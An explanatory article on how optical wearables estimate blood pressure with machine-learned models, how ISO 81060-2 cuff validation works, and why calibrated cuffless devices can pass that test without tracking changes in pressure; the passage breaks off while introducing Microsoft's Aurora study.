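# Can Blood Pressure Validation Standards Be Used to Audit Machine-Learned Readings from Wearable Optical Sensors?

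## How does a wearable turn light into a blood pressure number?

A cuffless blood pressure monitor estimates arterial pressure without compressing an artery. Watches, rings and wristbands of this kind shine light into the skin, measure how much comes back, and pass the signal to an algorithm, now usually machine-learned, that outputs a pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Monitors with a cuff have long had to prove their accuracy in validation studies, where investigators compare the device with a trusted measurement on a set number of people. Standards bodies, medical societies and regulators are now writing similar protocols for cuffless devices. One of the newest is *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). How much investigators can learn about a machine-learned estimator from such a protocol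 depends on how the estimator converts light into pressure.

### Measuring pressure with force

Blood pressure rises and falls with every heartbeat. It peaks at the systolic pressure as the heart ejects blood, then falls to the diastolic pressure before the next beat. In a reading of 120/80, the systolic pressure is 120 and the diastolic pressure is 80. Persistently high pressure, or hypertension, affects some 1.4 billion adults aged 30 to 79, according to a World Health Organization estimate cited in *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026). Close to half of them do not know they have it, which is why a monitor that people already wear is appealing.

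The established methods all compare the blood's pressure with a known pressure. The most direct is an arterial line, a thin tube that connects the blood in an artery to a pressure gauge. Because it is invasive, hospitals use it mainly in surgery and intensive care. A cuff measures pressure from outside the body. In auscultation, an observer inflates a cuff around the upper arm until it shuts the artery, then lets the air out slowly while listening with a stethoscope. The first tapping sound comes when blood begins to force its way through, and the cuff's pressure at that moment is the systolic reading. The sounds stop when blood flows smoothly again, and the cuff's pressure at that point is the diastolic reading.

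Most automatic cuffs use oscillometry instead. As the cuff deflates, the pulsing artery makes small ripples in the cuff's pressure, which are largest when the pressure outside the artery roughly equals the average pressure inside it. The monitor uses the cuff pressure at that point as the mean pressure. It estimates systolic and diastolic pressure as the cuff pressures at which the ripples are fixed fractions of their maximum size. In an example illustrated in *Cuffless Blood Pressure Measurement* (Mukkamala, Stergiou and Avolio, 2022), these fractions are about 0.55 for systolic and 0.85 for diastolic pressure. The fractions are population averages, and each brand has its own. An automatic cuff therefore also estimates blood pressure, but it starts from a measured pressure.

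### What the light records

Photoplethysmography (PPG) starts from something else. A small lamp shines into the skin and a detector picks up the light that scatters back or, in a fingertip clip, passes through. Haemoglobin absorbs light, so when a heartbeat swells the arteries, a little less of it reaches the detector. Garrett, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements*, describe the relation with a version of the Beer–Lambert law:

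$$\ln\frac{I_0}{I_t} = \varepsilon\, C\, l + G$$

Here *I₀* is the light going in, *I_t* the light coming out at time *t*, *ε* how strongly the absorber takes up light, *C* its concentration, *l* the length of the light's path through blood, and *G* the loss to scattering. Over a single heartbeat, the change in *I_t* comes mostly from *l*, which grows as the arteries widen. Pressure does not appear in the equation. PPG produces a curve of relative blood volume, with a small pulse on top of a large steady signal from skin, bone, muscle and veins.

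Volume and pressure move together, since a higher pressure stretches the artery further. How much further depends on the artery's wall, which contains muscle that tightens and relaxes within seconds to minutes. Mukkamala and colleagues illustrate this with two ways of raising blood pressure. Mental arithmetic raises it and enlarges the PPG pulse. A cold pressor test, in which the person typically holds a hand in ice water, raises it by a similar amount but shrinks the pulse, because the small arteries constrict. An algorithm that treated a bigger pulse as a higher pressure would correctly detect the rise during mental arithmetic but report a fall during the cold pressor test.

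Temperature and strap tightness also change the curve even when blood pressure stays the same, and movement and skin pigment affect its quality. Wrist height, by contrast, changes the actual pressure in the wrist. Moving the wrist 10 cm up or down relative to the heart lowers or raises that pressure by more than 7 mmHg.

### Timing the pulse

Designers can get round the size of the pulse by timing it. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave down the arteries, much faster than the blood itself travels. The Moens–Korteweg equation gives the wave's speed *v* in an elastic tube:

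$$v = \sqrt{\frac{E h}{2 r \rho}}$$

*E* is the stiffness of the artery wall, *h* its thickness, *r* the artery's radius and *ρ* the density of blood. A stiffer wall springs back faster, so the wave travels faster. Pressure affects the wave's speed through *E*, because the wall gets stiffer as the blood stretches it. Higher pressure therefore means a faster wave and a shorter pulse transit time, which is the time the wave takes to travel between two points on the body.

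A product that Japan's medical device regulator has approved shows the step from there to mmHg. Hongyo, Hirayama and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm*, tested software from the Japanese company Arblet that runs on data from a wristband. It assumes that stiffness grows exponentially with pressure, *E = E₀e^(αP)*. Put that into the equation above, write the speed as a distance *L* divided by the transit time *τ*, and solve for the pressure:

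$$P = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2 r \rho L^2}{E_0 h\, \tau^2}\right)$$

Apart from *τ* and the nearly constant density of blood, everything on the right side of the equation is a property of one person's arteries. If *α* is 0.017 per mmHg, a transit time 10% shorter corresponds to a pressure about 12 mmHg higher. But if the person's *E₀* is 10% above the value in the formula, the estimate is nearly 6 mmHg too high even with no change in transit time. Ageing and disease change that stiffness over months and years, and muscle tone changes it much faster.

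Timing a wave takes two points, which is awkward for a device that sits on one wrist. The usual substitute for the upstream point is the electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical signal. The interval from the ECG's spike to the pulse's arrival at the finger or wrist is the pulse arrival time, and it contains a delay that has nothing to do with the arteries. After the electrical signal, the heart muscle needs a moment to build up enough pressure to open the valve into the aorta. Physiologists call this the pre-ejection period:

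pulse arrival time = pre-ejection period + pulse transit time

Stress, medication and the force of the heart's contraction all affect the pre-ejection period, so a change in the heart can shorten the arrival time even when the arteries haven't changed.

In animals, transit time along the aorta tracks diastolic pressure very closely. Arrival time at the finger, which a wearable can measure, tracks blood pressure much less closely. Mukkamala and colleagues put its typical correlation with systolic pressure within one person at about −0.5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Squaring that correlation shows that arrival time accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in that person's systolic pressure. In the largest study they list, of 2,309 surgical patients, the correlation was −0.37.

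### Reading the pulse's shape

The alternative needs only the optical sensor. A clean PPG pulse has a steep rise, a peak, a notch on the way down and a second, lower bump from waves that reflect off the far end of the arterial tree. Stiffer arteries carry the reflected wave faster, so the pulse's shape should contain some information about pressure. Engineers measure the slope of the rise, the width of the pulse, the timing of the notch and the curve's second derivative, and look for combinations that correlate with high or low readings.

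The theory behind this is limited. The small arteries under the sensor stretch with a lag, so the PPG pulse is a smoothed copy of the pressure wave, and the amount of smoothing varies with muscle tone. The features can also change for reasons other than blood pressure. Potail and colleagues note that pulse width depends on heart rate, that pulse height responds to contact pressure, and that the notch is often missing at the wrist. *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* lists the incomplete understanding of the mechanism among the main obstacles to accuracy over weeks and months. Pulse shape has still become popular, partly because one sensor is cheap and partly because machine learning doesn't require a theory.

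### From recording to model

Alysis-001 uses both timing and shape, and its steps are typical. Once a minute, the wristband records for 10 seconds at 51.2 samples per second. Motion sensors classify each stretch as rest, light activity or vigorous activity, and the software makes no estimate during vigorous activity. It splits the remaining signal into single heartbeats, checks their quality, and computes a pressure for each beat that passes. It then averages these pressures to give one value a minute. For the comparison with a cuff, Hongyo and colleagues averaged those values again over half-hour periods.

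The signal needs cleaning, so developers usually filter out slow drift and noise and put each stretch on a common scale. However, filters can move the landmarks that the features depend on, and discarding bad stretches leaves a cleaner signal than the device records over a full day.

Developers train a model to convert the cleaned signal into mmHg. Arblet's developers collected 953 recordings from people sitting at rest, paired with reference readings from a manual dial gauge, and 150 from people walking on a treadmill, paired with readings from an automatic cuff. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to bring its outputs as close as possible to those reference readings. A deep network may use no hand-made features and take the raw or lightly processed curve as its input. This is still the less common design. *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring* (Cisnal,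 Podder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies and found that 27 used raw signals. Some models go further and reconstruct the entire arterial pressure wave, from which the developers read off the peak and the trough.

Academic groups seldom have data from a wristband trial, so many train their models on hospital records from patients who had both an arterial line and a fingertip sensor. The widely used PulseDB holds about 5.2 million ten-second segments from 5,361 patients. The average patient contributes nearly a thousand segments, so the dataset covers far fewer people than its size suggests.

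Training measures only how closely the model's output matches the reference, so the model does not have to use the physics of arteries. If older people in the data have higher pressures and pulse shape indicates age, the model can lower its error by estimating age.

### With a cuff reading or without

Because the constants in the timing formula differ from person to person, most cuffless devices on the market need calibration, in which the user takes a reading with an ordinary cuff and the software ties its signal to that value. The FDA calls this initialization. Mukkamala and colleagues describe a common compromise that uses a simpler form of the timing equation, *P = K₁/τ + K₂*. A single cuff reading fixes *K₂*, and the developer's formula calculates *K₁* from facts such as the user's age. Because arteries change, the user has to repeat the procedure. At the time of their review, Samsung's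 watch required it every four weeks and Aktiia's wristband at least monthly. The American Heart Association's *Cuffless Devices for the Measurement of Blood Pressure* (2025) notes that the output of such devices often represents a change from the calibration reading.

Calibration-free devices don't require a cuff reading. Many still require the user's age, height and weight, as Alysis-001 does, and some writers confusingly call this calibration too. Hongyo and colleagues maintain that the result depends mainly on the sensor signals and that the personal details only refine it. A stricter design would use only the sensor signals.

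In a study of 1,249 people that Garrett and colleagues summarise, the spread of systolic errors among the younger participants was 13.6 mmHg without calibration and 9.5 mmHg with it. By a count of the studies in the review by Cisnal and colleagues, models built on equations for the circulation needed calibration more often (11 of 14 studies) than models that learned a direct mapping from data (28 of 63). A large training set may let a network infer a new person's arterial constants from the pulse, or it may only let the network infer the usual pressure for similar people.

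### Scoring the estimates

To measure an estimator's accuracy, researchers need a reference reading taken at nearly the same time. The FDA draft recommends auscultation for devices that give occasional readings and an arterial line for those that measure continuously. For daily life and sleep, researchers use ambulatory monitoring, in which the participant wears an automatic cuff that inflates about every half hour for 24 hours. All of these methods are imperfect. Auscultation, for instance, tends to underestimate systolic pressure inside the artery and overestimate diastolic pressure.

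The error is the estimate minus the reference. Five invented systolic readings, in mmHg, are enough to show the three usual summaries:

| Reference | Estimate | Error | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 128 | +10 | 10 |
| 126 | 130 | +4 | 4 |
| 134 | 135 | +1 | 1 |
| 142 | 136 | −6 | 6 |
| 150 | 141 | −9 | 9 |

The mean error is the average of the third column, which is 0, so the device reads neither high nor low on average. The standard deviation (SD) of the error measures how widely the errors scatter around that average, and here it is 7.6. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the last column, which is 6. Validation protocols for cuffs set limits of about 5 mmHg for the mean error and 8 mmHg for the SD, while many machine-learning papers report only MAE. Readers can't work out the mean error and SD from MAE without knowing how the errors are distributed. If the errors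 follow a bell curve centred on zero, MAE is about 0.8 times the SD.

These five estimates are within both limits, but they vary too little. The references span 32 mmHg, from 118 to 150, while the estimates span only 13. Low pressures come out too high and high ones too low, as if the estimates were pulled toward a typical value. A model given only the wearer's age, weight and last cuff reading would behave in much the same way, and might still be fairly accurate. Mukkamala and colleagues found a few studies that compared such models with versions that also had the finger's PPG signal, and adding the signal cut the error by about 10%. What would show that the number on a watch is a measurement of its wearer's blood pressure and not a plausible guess?

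## What must a cuff monitor do to pass validation?

The accepted evidence for a cuff monitor is a clinical study in which the device and trained listeners take turns measuring pressure on the same arm. The study follows ISO 81060-2, which clinicians call the Universal Standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) and the European Society of Hypertension agreed on it in 2018. *Recommendations and Practical Guidance for Performing and Reporting Validation Studies* (Stergiou, Palatini and colleagues, 2019) gives investigators step-by-step instructions for applying the standard.

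### Recruiting 85 people

Investigators need at least 85 people older than 12. Each provides three comparisons between device and reference, which makes 255. The first 85 volunteers through the door won't do, because most of them could have similar, normal pressures and a monitor would then face an easy test. The standard therefore sets minimum shares:

| Quota | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Sex | 30% men, 30% women |
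| Systolic reference readings | 5% at or below 100 mmHg, 20% at or above 140, 5% at or above 160 |
| Diastolic reference readings | 5% at or below 60 mmHg, 20% at or above 85, 5% at or above 100 |
| Arm size, device with one cuff | 40% of people in each half of the cuff's size range, 20% in each outer quarter, 10% in each outer eighth |
| Arm size, device with several cuffs | With *n* cuffs, a share of 1/(2*n*) of the people on each, and 40% of those in each half of that cuff's range |

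Arm size and pressure level have quotas because they affect a cuff's accuracy most. Age has no quota beyond the minimum. AAMI (2002), the edition of the AAMI standard from which ISO took much of its method, dropped an earlier age quota, reasoning that age matters less and that splitting 85 people into age bands would not support meaningful comparisons. That reasoning is specific to cuffs, because ageing changes the arteries that an optical sensor's estimate depends on.

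The pressure quotas are percentages of the reference readings. Each person supplies four, so a study of 85 people has 340. At least 5% of these, or 17, must be systolic pressures of 160 mmHg or more, and five people can supply them. A monitor can therefore meet the standard with only about 15 comparisons in that range, where a doctor would most want it to be accurate.

Cuff monitors may perform differently on some groups, including pregnant women, children under three and people with arms more than 42 cm around, so these groups need separate studies. Once a monitor has passed in the general population, its maker can usually extend the claim to one of these groups by testing 35 more people from it, or 45 for pregnancy. Stergiou and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on a reference method for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and investigators exclude anyone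 with an arrhythmia from the main study.

### Nine readings on one arm

Two observers take the reference readings by ear, and they must show before the study that their readings agree. They take 50 simultaneous readings on five people, with pressures ranging from 110/60 to 190/110 mmHg. At least 45 of the 50 differences between them must be 5 mmHg or less, and at least 48 must be 10 mmHg or less. Observers who don't meet both limits get more training.

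The participant sits quietly for five minutes with back and arm supported, feet flat on the floor and the middle of the upper arm level with the heart. Nobody talks. The observers listen through a double-headed stethoscope and watch two connected pressure gauges, and neither can see the other's reading or the device's. The average of their two readings is the reference reading. A supervisor then swaps the cuff and takes a reading with the device.

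This opening pair only settles the participant and does not count. The team then alternates: reference, device, reference, device, reference, device, reference, with a minute's pause after each change of cuff. The investigators compare each device reading with the average of the reference readings just before and just after it, which cancels out any steady drift in the person's pressure. An invented systolic example:

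| Reference before | Device | Reference after | Average reference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | 141 | 134 | 136 | +5 |
| 134 | 137 | 136 | 135 | +2 |
| 136 | 133 | 132 | 134 | −1 |

This person contributes three single errors (+5, +2 and −1) and one averaged error (+2). The pass rules use both.

Two rules protect the quality of the reference readings. If the observers differ by more than 4 mmHg, the team discards the comparison and takes another, up to eight per person. If any two of the four reference readings differ by more than 12 mmHg systolic or 8 diastolic, the person leaves the study. (For at most a tenth of the sample, investigators may instead keep such people with two good comparisons rather than three.) The study therefore measures accuracy on people whose pressure is steady. This is a reasonable test of a cuff, which takes a new measurement each time it inflates, but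 a poor test of a wearable meant to track changes.

### The two pass rules

Criterion 1 requires the 255 individual errors to have a mean within 5 mmHg of zero and a standard deviation of no more than 8 mmHg.

Criterion 2 applies to the 85 per-person averages, and the SD it allows shrinks as the mean error grows:

| Mean error (mmHg, either direction) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
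| Largest SD allowed (mmHg) | 6.95 | 6.87 | 6.65 | 6.25 | 5.64 | 4.79 |

A monitor has to meet both criteria for systolic pressure and again for diastolic.

The odd-looking numbers in criterion 2 come from a simple aim. AAMI's committee decided that an error of up to 10 mmHg in a person's averaged reading was tolerable, and that a monitor should have an estimated 85% chance or better of staying within it. If the errors follow a bell curve with mean *d* and standard deviation *s*, the chance *p* is the area under the curve between −10 and +10:

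$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{10-d}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-10-d}{s}\right)$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. Setting *p* to 0.85 and solving for *s* gives the limit on *s* for any *d*.

If a monitor has no mean error, the 15% of intolerable errors split evenly, 7.5% too high and 7.5% too low. On a bell curve, 7.5% of values lie more than 1.44 standard deviations above the mean, so 10 mmHg must equal 1.44 standard deviations, and *s* is 10/1.44, or 6.95 mmHg. If a monitor instead reads 5 mmHg too high on average, the upper limit is 5 mmHg from the mean error and the lower limit is 15 mmHg from it, so nearly all the intolerable errors are too high. Since 15% of values on a bell curve lie more than 1.04 standard deviations above the mean, *s* falls to 5/1.04, or about 4.8 mmHg.

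By the same formula, a monitor that just meets criterion 1, with a mean error of 5 mmHg and an SD of 8 mmHg, has 27% of its errors above +10 mmHg and 3% below −10 mmHg, so only 70% of its readings fall within 10 mmHg of the reference. With the same SD and no mean error, 79% would. Criterion 1 alone passes both monitors because its limits are fixed, so AAMI made the SD limit depend on the mean error.

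Criterion 1 is still useful because averaging three readings hides erratic ones. Suppose a monitor has no consistent error on anyone, but its single readings scatter randomly with an SD of 11. Averaging three readings divides the SD by √3, to about 6.4, so the monitor meets criterion 2 but fails criterion 1. If a monitor's readings are instead steady but wrong by a fixed amount for each person, averaging doesn't reduce the errors. An SD of 8 across single readings stays at 8 across people, and the monitor fails criterion 2.

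The limits describe the accuracy that a committee thought useful and achievable. None of the choices behind them was based on a calculation of medical harm. AAMI took the 5 mmHg limit largely from published data on how accurately highly trained technicians could measure pressure by hand, and it concedes that the choice of 255 comparisons "remains somewhat arbitrary".

### A monitor that passed

*Validation of the Withings BPM Core Device for Self-Blood Pressure Measurements* (Hakobyan, Zelveian and colleagues, 2023) tested an automatic upper-arm cuff for home use. The team randomly picked one of three units supplied by the manufacturer. They selected 86 people at a cardiology institute in Yerevan and analysed 85, excluding one because of a device failure. The two observers' systolic readings agreed closely, with a mean difference of −0.2 mmHg and an SD of 2.1 mmHg.

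| | Systolic | Diastolic | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: mean error | −0.6 | 0.1 | within ±5 |
| Criterion 1: SD of single errors | 4.8 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Criterion 2: SD of per-person errors | 3.2 | 2.6 | 6.91 systolic, 6.95 diastolic |

This passes comfortably. With these systolic figures, about 96% of single readings would fall within 10 mmHg of the reference if the errors follow a bell curve. A more recent study, *Validation of COMBIOMED HIPERMAX* (2024), reported similar single-reading errors for another cuff monitor, 1.2 ± 4.9 mmHg systolic and 0.8 ± 4.9 mmHg diastolic, in 85 of the 92 people recruited.

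In the Withings study, the SD of the systolic errors fell from 4.8 mmHg for individual readings to 3.2 mmHg when each person's three errors were averaged. Averaging reduces scatter from one reading to the next but leaves any error that recurs in the same person. If the three errors per person are otherwise independent, the drop implies a recurring error with an SD of only about 2 mmHg and reading-to-reading scatter of about 4.4 mmHg. Most of this monitor's error would therefore shrink if the user took several readings and averaged them.

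Withings partly funded the study, though Hakobyan and colleagues state that they designed, ran and analysed it independently of the company. They limit their conclusion to the general population and warn that, for unknown reasons, some people's readings vary much more on automatic cuffs than by stethoscope. They therefore recommend checking such a monitor's accuracy on the person who will use it.

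### How three protocols became one

AAMI published the first standard for automatic cuff monitors in 1987. Its fixed limits, 5 mmHg for the mean error and 8 mmHg for the SD, are still criterion 1. The British Hypertension Society followed in 1990 and revised its protocol in 1993, according to Medaval's *Clinical Validation Protocols for Blood Pressure Monitors*. The British protocol used grades instead of a mean and SD. *Improved Measurement of Blood Pressure by Extraction of Characteristic Features* defines grade A as at least 60% of readings within 5 mmHg of the reference, 85% within 10 and 95% within 15. Grade B, the minimum pass, requires 50%, 75% and 90%. If a monitor has no mean error and its errors follow a bell curve, grade A corresponds to an SD of about 5.9 mmHg or less and grade B to about 7.4 or less, so the British pass mark was slightly stricter than AAMI's limit of 8.

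The European Society of Hypertension published a third protocol in 2002 and revised it in 2010. It required only 33 participants, which made studies cheaper. Friedman and colleagues calculated that the smaller sample cut statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, from 98% to 70%.

ISO absorbed the AAMI standard into the first edition of ISO 81060-2 in 2009. The 2018 edition united the three bodies behind a single protocol and kept the sample of 85. An amendment in 2020 tightened the rules on arm size, which at least one team had not planned for. In *Validation of the ABPMpro ambulatory blood pressure monitor in the general population*, only 7.9% of participants had arms more than 39 cm around, while the amended standard required 20%. The investigators accepted that they had not validated the monitor for that group. A second amendment followed in 2024. A further revision was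 under way by February 2026, according to a *Letter to the Editor* by Alpert, Sola and Friedman on behalf of the ISO working group.

### What 85 people can establish

A study estimates a monitor's accuracy from a sample, and another 85 people would give a somewhat different answer. AAMI worked out how different. With *n* people, there is a 90% chance that the estimated share of tolerable errors lies within this distance of the true share:

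$$\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{2\pi(n-1)}}$$

For 85 people this comes to 0.07, or 7 percentage points. A monitor that barely passes with an estimated 85% could therefore have a true share as low as 78%, and there is a 5% chance that it is even lower. The formula is for the worst case, so the margin is usually somewhat narrower. For 33 people the formula gives 12 points. Halving the margin of an 85-person study would take about four times as many people.

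AAMI also calculated how often monitors of known quality would pass criterion 2 for one of the two pressures:

| True mean error (mmHg) | True SD (mmHg) | True share of people within 10 mmHg | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 6 | 86% | 66% |
| 0 | 7 | 85% | 45% |
| 2 | 7 | 83% | 26% |
| 3 | 7 | 81% | 11% |
| 5 | 8 | 70% | 0% |

The study reliably separates good monitors from bad ones. Monitors near the pass mark have close to an even chance of passing, and one that truly meets the 85% aim can fail a third of the time or more. Passing is even harder for a borderline monitor because it must pass on both systolic and diastolic pressure.

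A manufacturer can, however, run another study if the first one fails. Hakobyan and colleagues point out that the protocol does not specify how many studies a monitor needs, so one success seems to be enough. If a monitor has a 45% chance of passing each study, its chance of passing at least one of three independent studies is 1 − 0.55³, or 83%. Even the monitor with an 11% chance, which is worse than the standard intends to allow, would pass at least one of the three about 30% of the time.

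This would matter less if every study were published. Stergiou and colleagues call for investigators to register validation studies in advance, at least for monitors already on the market, so that a device that fails cannot stay on recommended lists just because nobody published the result. They also want manufacturers to share the raw data, but *History and evolution of blood pressure measurement* (2024) reports that some have declined researchers' requests for validation data. A published pass with figures far inside the limits, like the Withings result, is therefore much stronger evidence than the word "validated" on a box.

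Another weakness is that criterion 2 assumes errors follow a bell curve. Suppose a monitor is good for 83 of the 85 people, with no mean error and an SD of 4 mmHg, but reads 30 mmHg too high on the other two. The overall mean error is 0.7 mmHg and the SD about 6, which is inside the limit of 6.90. The monitor meets criterion 2 but would be dangerously wrong for roughly one user in forty. Investigators have to publish a plot of all the errors, and a reader would spot the two people there but not in the summary statistics. For the same reason, 85 people are too few to show whether a monitor works equally well in every subgroup.

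The arithmetic also depends on investigators following the rest of the protocol, but many researchers apply only its pass mark. Yu and Lowe (2026), in *Advancements and challenges in blood pressure monitoring using pulse wave propagation*, found that developers of cuffless methods commonly claim accuracy because their mean error is under 5 mmHg and their SD under 8, often citing an edition of the AAMI standard from the 1990s. These developers' studies tend to have fewer than 85 people and a narrow range of pressures. An SD of 7 from 20 healthy students is much weaker evidence than the same SD from a full validation study.

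*Credence of device acceptability* (Lowe, Yu and Chandel, 2025) introduces a score for comparing such results. The score is the probability that a device is as accurate as the standard requires, given its errors, the number of people in the study and the spread of their pressures. A wrist monitor with a cuff, tested under ISO 81060-2, scored above 99%. An early cuffless device based on pulse transit time scored lower on systolic pressure because its study had fewer participants and a narrower range of pressures, although its mean error and SD were also within the ISO limits. When Yu and Lowe applied the score to 22 studies of timing-based methods published between 2015 and 2025, only five scored above 95% for both systolic and diastolic pressure.

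Recruiting more people would fix that problem, but it would not make ISO 81060-2 the right test, since Stergiou and colleagues state that the standard is not appropriate for continuous cuffless monitors.

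## Why can a cuffless wearable pass the cuff test without tracking blood pressure?

In a validation study, participants calibrate most cuffless devices with a cuff reading. A few minutes later, investigators compare the device's output with another reading from the same resting person, so the calibration reading already provides roughly the right answer. A cuff monitor doesn't have this advantage because it measures the pressure afresh at every inflation.

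Hove, Sæter and colleagues (2024), in *A prototype photoplethysmography-based cuffless device shows promising results in tracking changes*, explain that people usually calibrate cuffless devices at rest, and that in a short resting test their pressure hardly moves from that reading. A device can therefore look accurate in that test and still be wrong a month later, or whenever the wearer's pressure changes a lot. Some manufacturers market cuffless devices as validated under ISO 81060-2 or the European Society of Hypertension's 2010 protocol, though neither covers them.

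### A device that repeats its calibration reading

Imagine a wristband with no working sensor. It stores the cuff reading that its owner enters and shows that number until the next calibration. Here is how it might do on five people in a validation study, with invented systolic readings in mmHg:

| Calibration reading, still on display | Reference in the test | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | 109 | −5 |
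| 122 | 117 | +5 |
| 138 | 141 | −3 |
| 146 | 139 | +7 |
| 168 | 172 | −4 |

The mean error is 0 and the SD is 5.6, so the wristband is well inside the limits of criterion 1. The displayed and reference readings have a correlation of 0.97, so they would look closely matched on a graph.

Suppose that in a full study, the change in people's resting pressure between calibration and test has an SD of 6 mmHg, with rises as common as falls. The wristband's errors then have a mean of 0 and an SD of 6, within the limit of 8. Averaging each person's errors for criterion 2 can't raise the SD, so the wristband is within that criterion's limit too. Based on AAMI's figures, it has a 98% chance of passing for one of the two pressures.

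The protocol also helps the wristband pass by excluding people whose pressure is unsteady. Its quotas for high and low pressure don't stop the wristband from passing, because each participant's calibration reading already places them in the right range.

Suppose a wearer calibrates at 150 mmHg and then starts taking a drug that lowers the pressure to 135. The wristband still shows 150, which is 15 mmHg too high. Because 150 is above 140, a common threshold for hypertension, a doctor may conclude that the drug has failed. At the next calibration the display drops to 135, and the wearer could easily credit the wristband with a change that only the cuff detected.

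The wristband would also show no fall in blood pressure during sleep for anyone. Potail and colleagues note that pressure falls by 10 to 20% during sleep in many people, and that people without this fall tend to have a higher cardiovascular risk. For someone at 150 mmHg, the fall would be 15 to 30 mmHg.

### Why a real sensor can behave like the fake

A model with a working sensor can end up close to the fake wristband, because training on resting data rewards estimates that stay near the calibration reading. A simple estimator shows how:

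$$\hat{P} = P_{cal} + wD, \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

*P_cal* is the calibration reading, *D* is the change in pressure that the sensor's signal suggests, and *w* is the share of that change that the model adds to the estimate. The formula on the right gives the value of *w* with the smallest error if the true changes and the sensor's errors are both normally distributed. *s* is the SD of the true changes in the training data, and *n* is the SD of the sensor's errors. If *w* is 0, the device always reports the calibration reading, as the fake wristband does.

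Suppose *n* is 9 mmHg. The table compares the fake with three versions of the device, one trained on data with small changes, one on medium changes and one on large changes. All four go through the same resting test, in which true changes have an SD of 6 mmHg.

| SD of changes in the training data (mmHg) | *w* | SD of error in the resting test (mmHg) | Fall shown when pressure falls by 15 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
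| Fake wristband, no sensor | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 7.6 | 12.5 |

All four meet criterion 1. The version with the best score shows less than a third of the drug's effect, and the fake wristband scores better than the two versions that show most of that effect.

The same formula can be used to interpret published improvements. Adding the sensor shrinks the SD of the error from *s* to *s*√(1 − *w*). Mukkamala and colleagues found a few studies in which finger PPG cut the error by about 10%, which would make *w* about 0.19. On these assumptions, a device would show a 15 mmHg fall in pressure as a fall of about 3 mmHg. Mukkamala and colleagues also caution that it is hard to tell what the sensor adds, because pressure often varies little in studies of pulse shape and many models also use demographic details.

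Some teams have seen this in their own models. *Analysis of Pulse Arrival Time as an Indicator of Blood Pressure* describes a diastolic model, built from surgery records, that satisfied the AAMI and British error limits even though its estimates had a weak or even negative correlation with the reference for some patients. *Accuracy of non-invasive cuffless blood pressure in the intensive care unit* reports that both of its models satisfied the cuff criterion, but warns that a cuffless device that does so may still be inaccurate.

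### Guessing from age, sex and weight

A fake version of a calibration-free device has no cuff reading to repeat, but it could show the typical blood pressure for someone of the wearer's age, sex and weight.

In *Beyond the Cuff*, Sola, Arderiu and colleagues collected 668,080 pairs of wrist PPG and cuff readings from 32,152 people in Europe. They trained several models on most of these people and tested them on 4,823 others. For the models that used only age, sex, body mass index and heart rate, alone or in combination, the estimates had a correlation below 0.35 with the cuff readings, so they explained at most about 12% of the variation. The average participant was 56, and age would probably explain more in a group with more young adults.

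The pressure quotas in ISO 81060-2 make it hard for a device to pass by guessing from the average and personal details. The narrowest spread of systolic readings that the quotas allow has 5% at exactly 100 mmHg, 15% at 140, 5% at 160 and the other 75% at 136. Even that spread has an SD of 9.8 mmHg, so a device that always showed the average would exceed the limit of 8 mmHg on the SD of its errors. Using personal details that explained 12% of the variation would only reduce that SD to 9.2. Real samples vary more, and if the readings have an SD of 20, an estimator has to explain 84% of their variation to get the SD of its errors down to 8.

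Without the quotas, a device can pass much more easily by guessing. The 38 healthy adults in the study by Hove and colleagues had a mean diastolic pressure of 73 mmHg (SD 7.1) when lying down. A device that showed 73 for all of them would meet criterion 1 for diastolic pressure.

Sola and colleagues found that PPG predicted cuff readings much better than personal details did. Its correlation with the cuff readings was 0.63 for systolic pressure, which corresponds to about 40% of the variation. The researchers all work for the wristband maker Aktiia, but the dataset is large and the gap is wide, so the result is good evidence that the light signal contains information about a person's pressure that age and weight don't.

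The correlation is weaker evidence that the signal follows a person's pressure over time, because it pools about 21 readings from each person with those of thousands of others, and people differ from each other in lasting ways. If the model has learned to associate a certain pulse shape with stiff arteries, which go with high pressure, it can rank people by pressure fairly well. But the arteries may still be stiff after a drug has lowered the pressure. Passing the cuff test would therefore show that a calibration-free device's sensor can tell people with high pressure from people with low pressure, but not that it can detect the drug's effect. A calibrated device can pass without its sensor being able to tell these people apart.

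Developers can also improve the score without improving the sensing. *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* (2026) found that none of the existing PPG models it tested met the ISO limits, and that adding age, sex and body mass index improved all of them. These details change little or not at all when the wearer's blood pressure changes. On new people, some deep-learning models are barely more accurate than predicting the average blood pressure in their training data.

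### What the sensors added in the Aurora study

Investigators can find out what a sensor contributes by comparing its readings with those of a baseline predictor that has the same personal details and calibration reading but no signal. Microsoft Research did this in its Aurora project, one of the largest studies of cuffless measurement. *A Comparison of Wearable Tonometry, Photoplethysmography, and Electrocardiography for Cuffless Measurement*, by Mieloszyk, Twede and colleagues, describes 1,125 people aged 21 to 85, about half of them women, with normal to high blood pressure.

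The researchers measured participants' blood pressure in a laboratory over a 24-hour period, and some participants also wore a monitor in daily life. Participants wore a PPG sensor, an ECG, a motion sensor and a tonometer (a force sensor that presses on the artery at the wrist). The reference readings came from either a trained listener or an automatic cuff. The researchers built models from different groups of signals and compared them with what they called challenging baselines.

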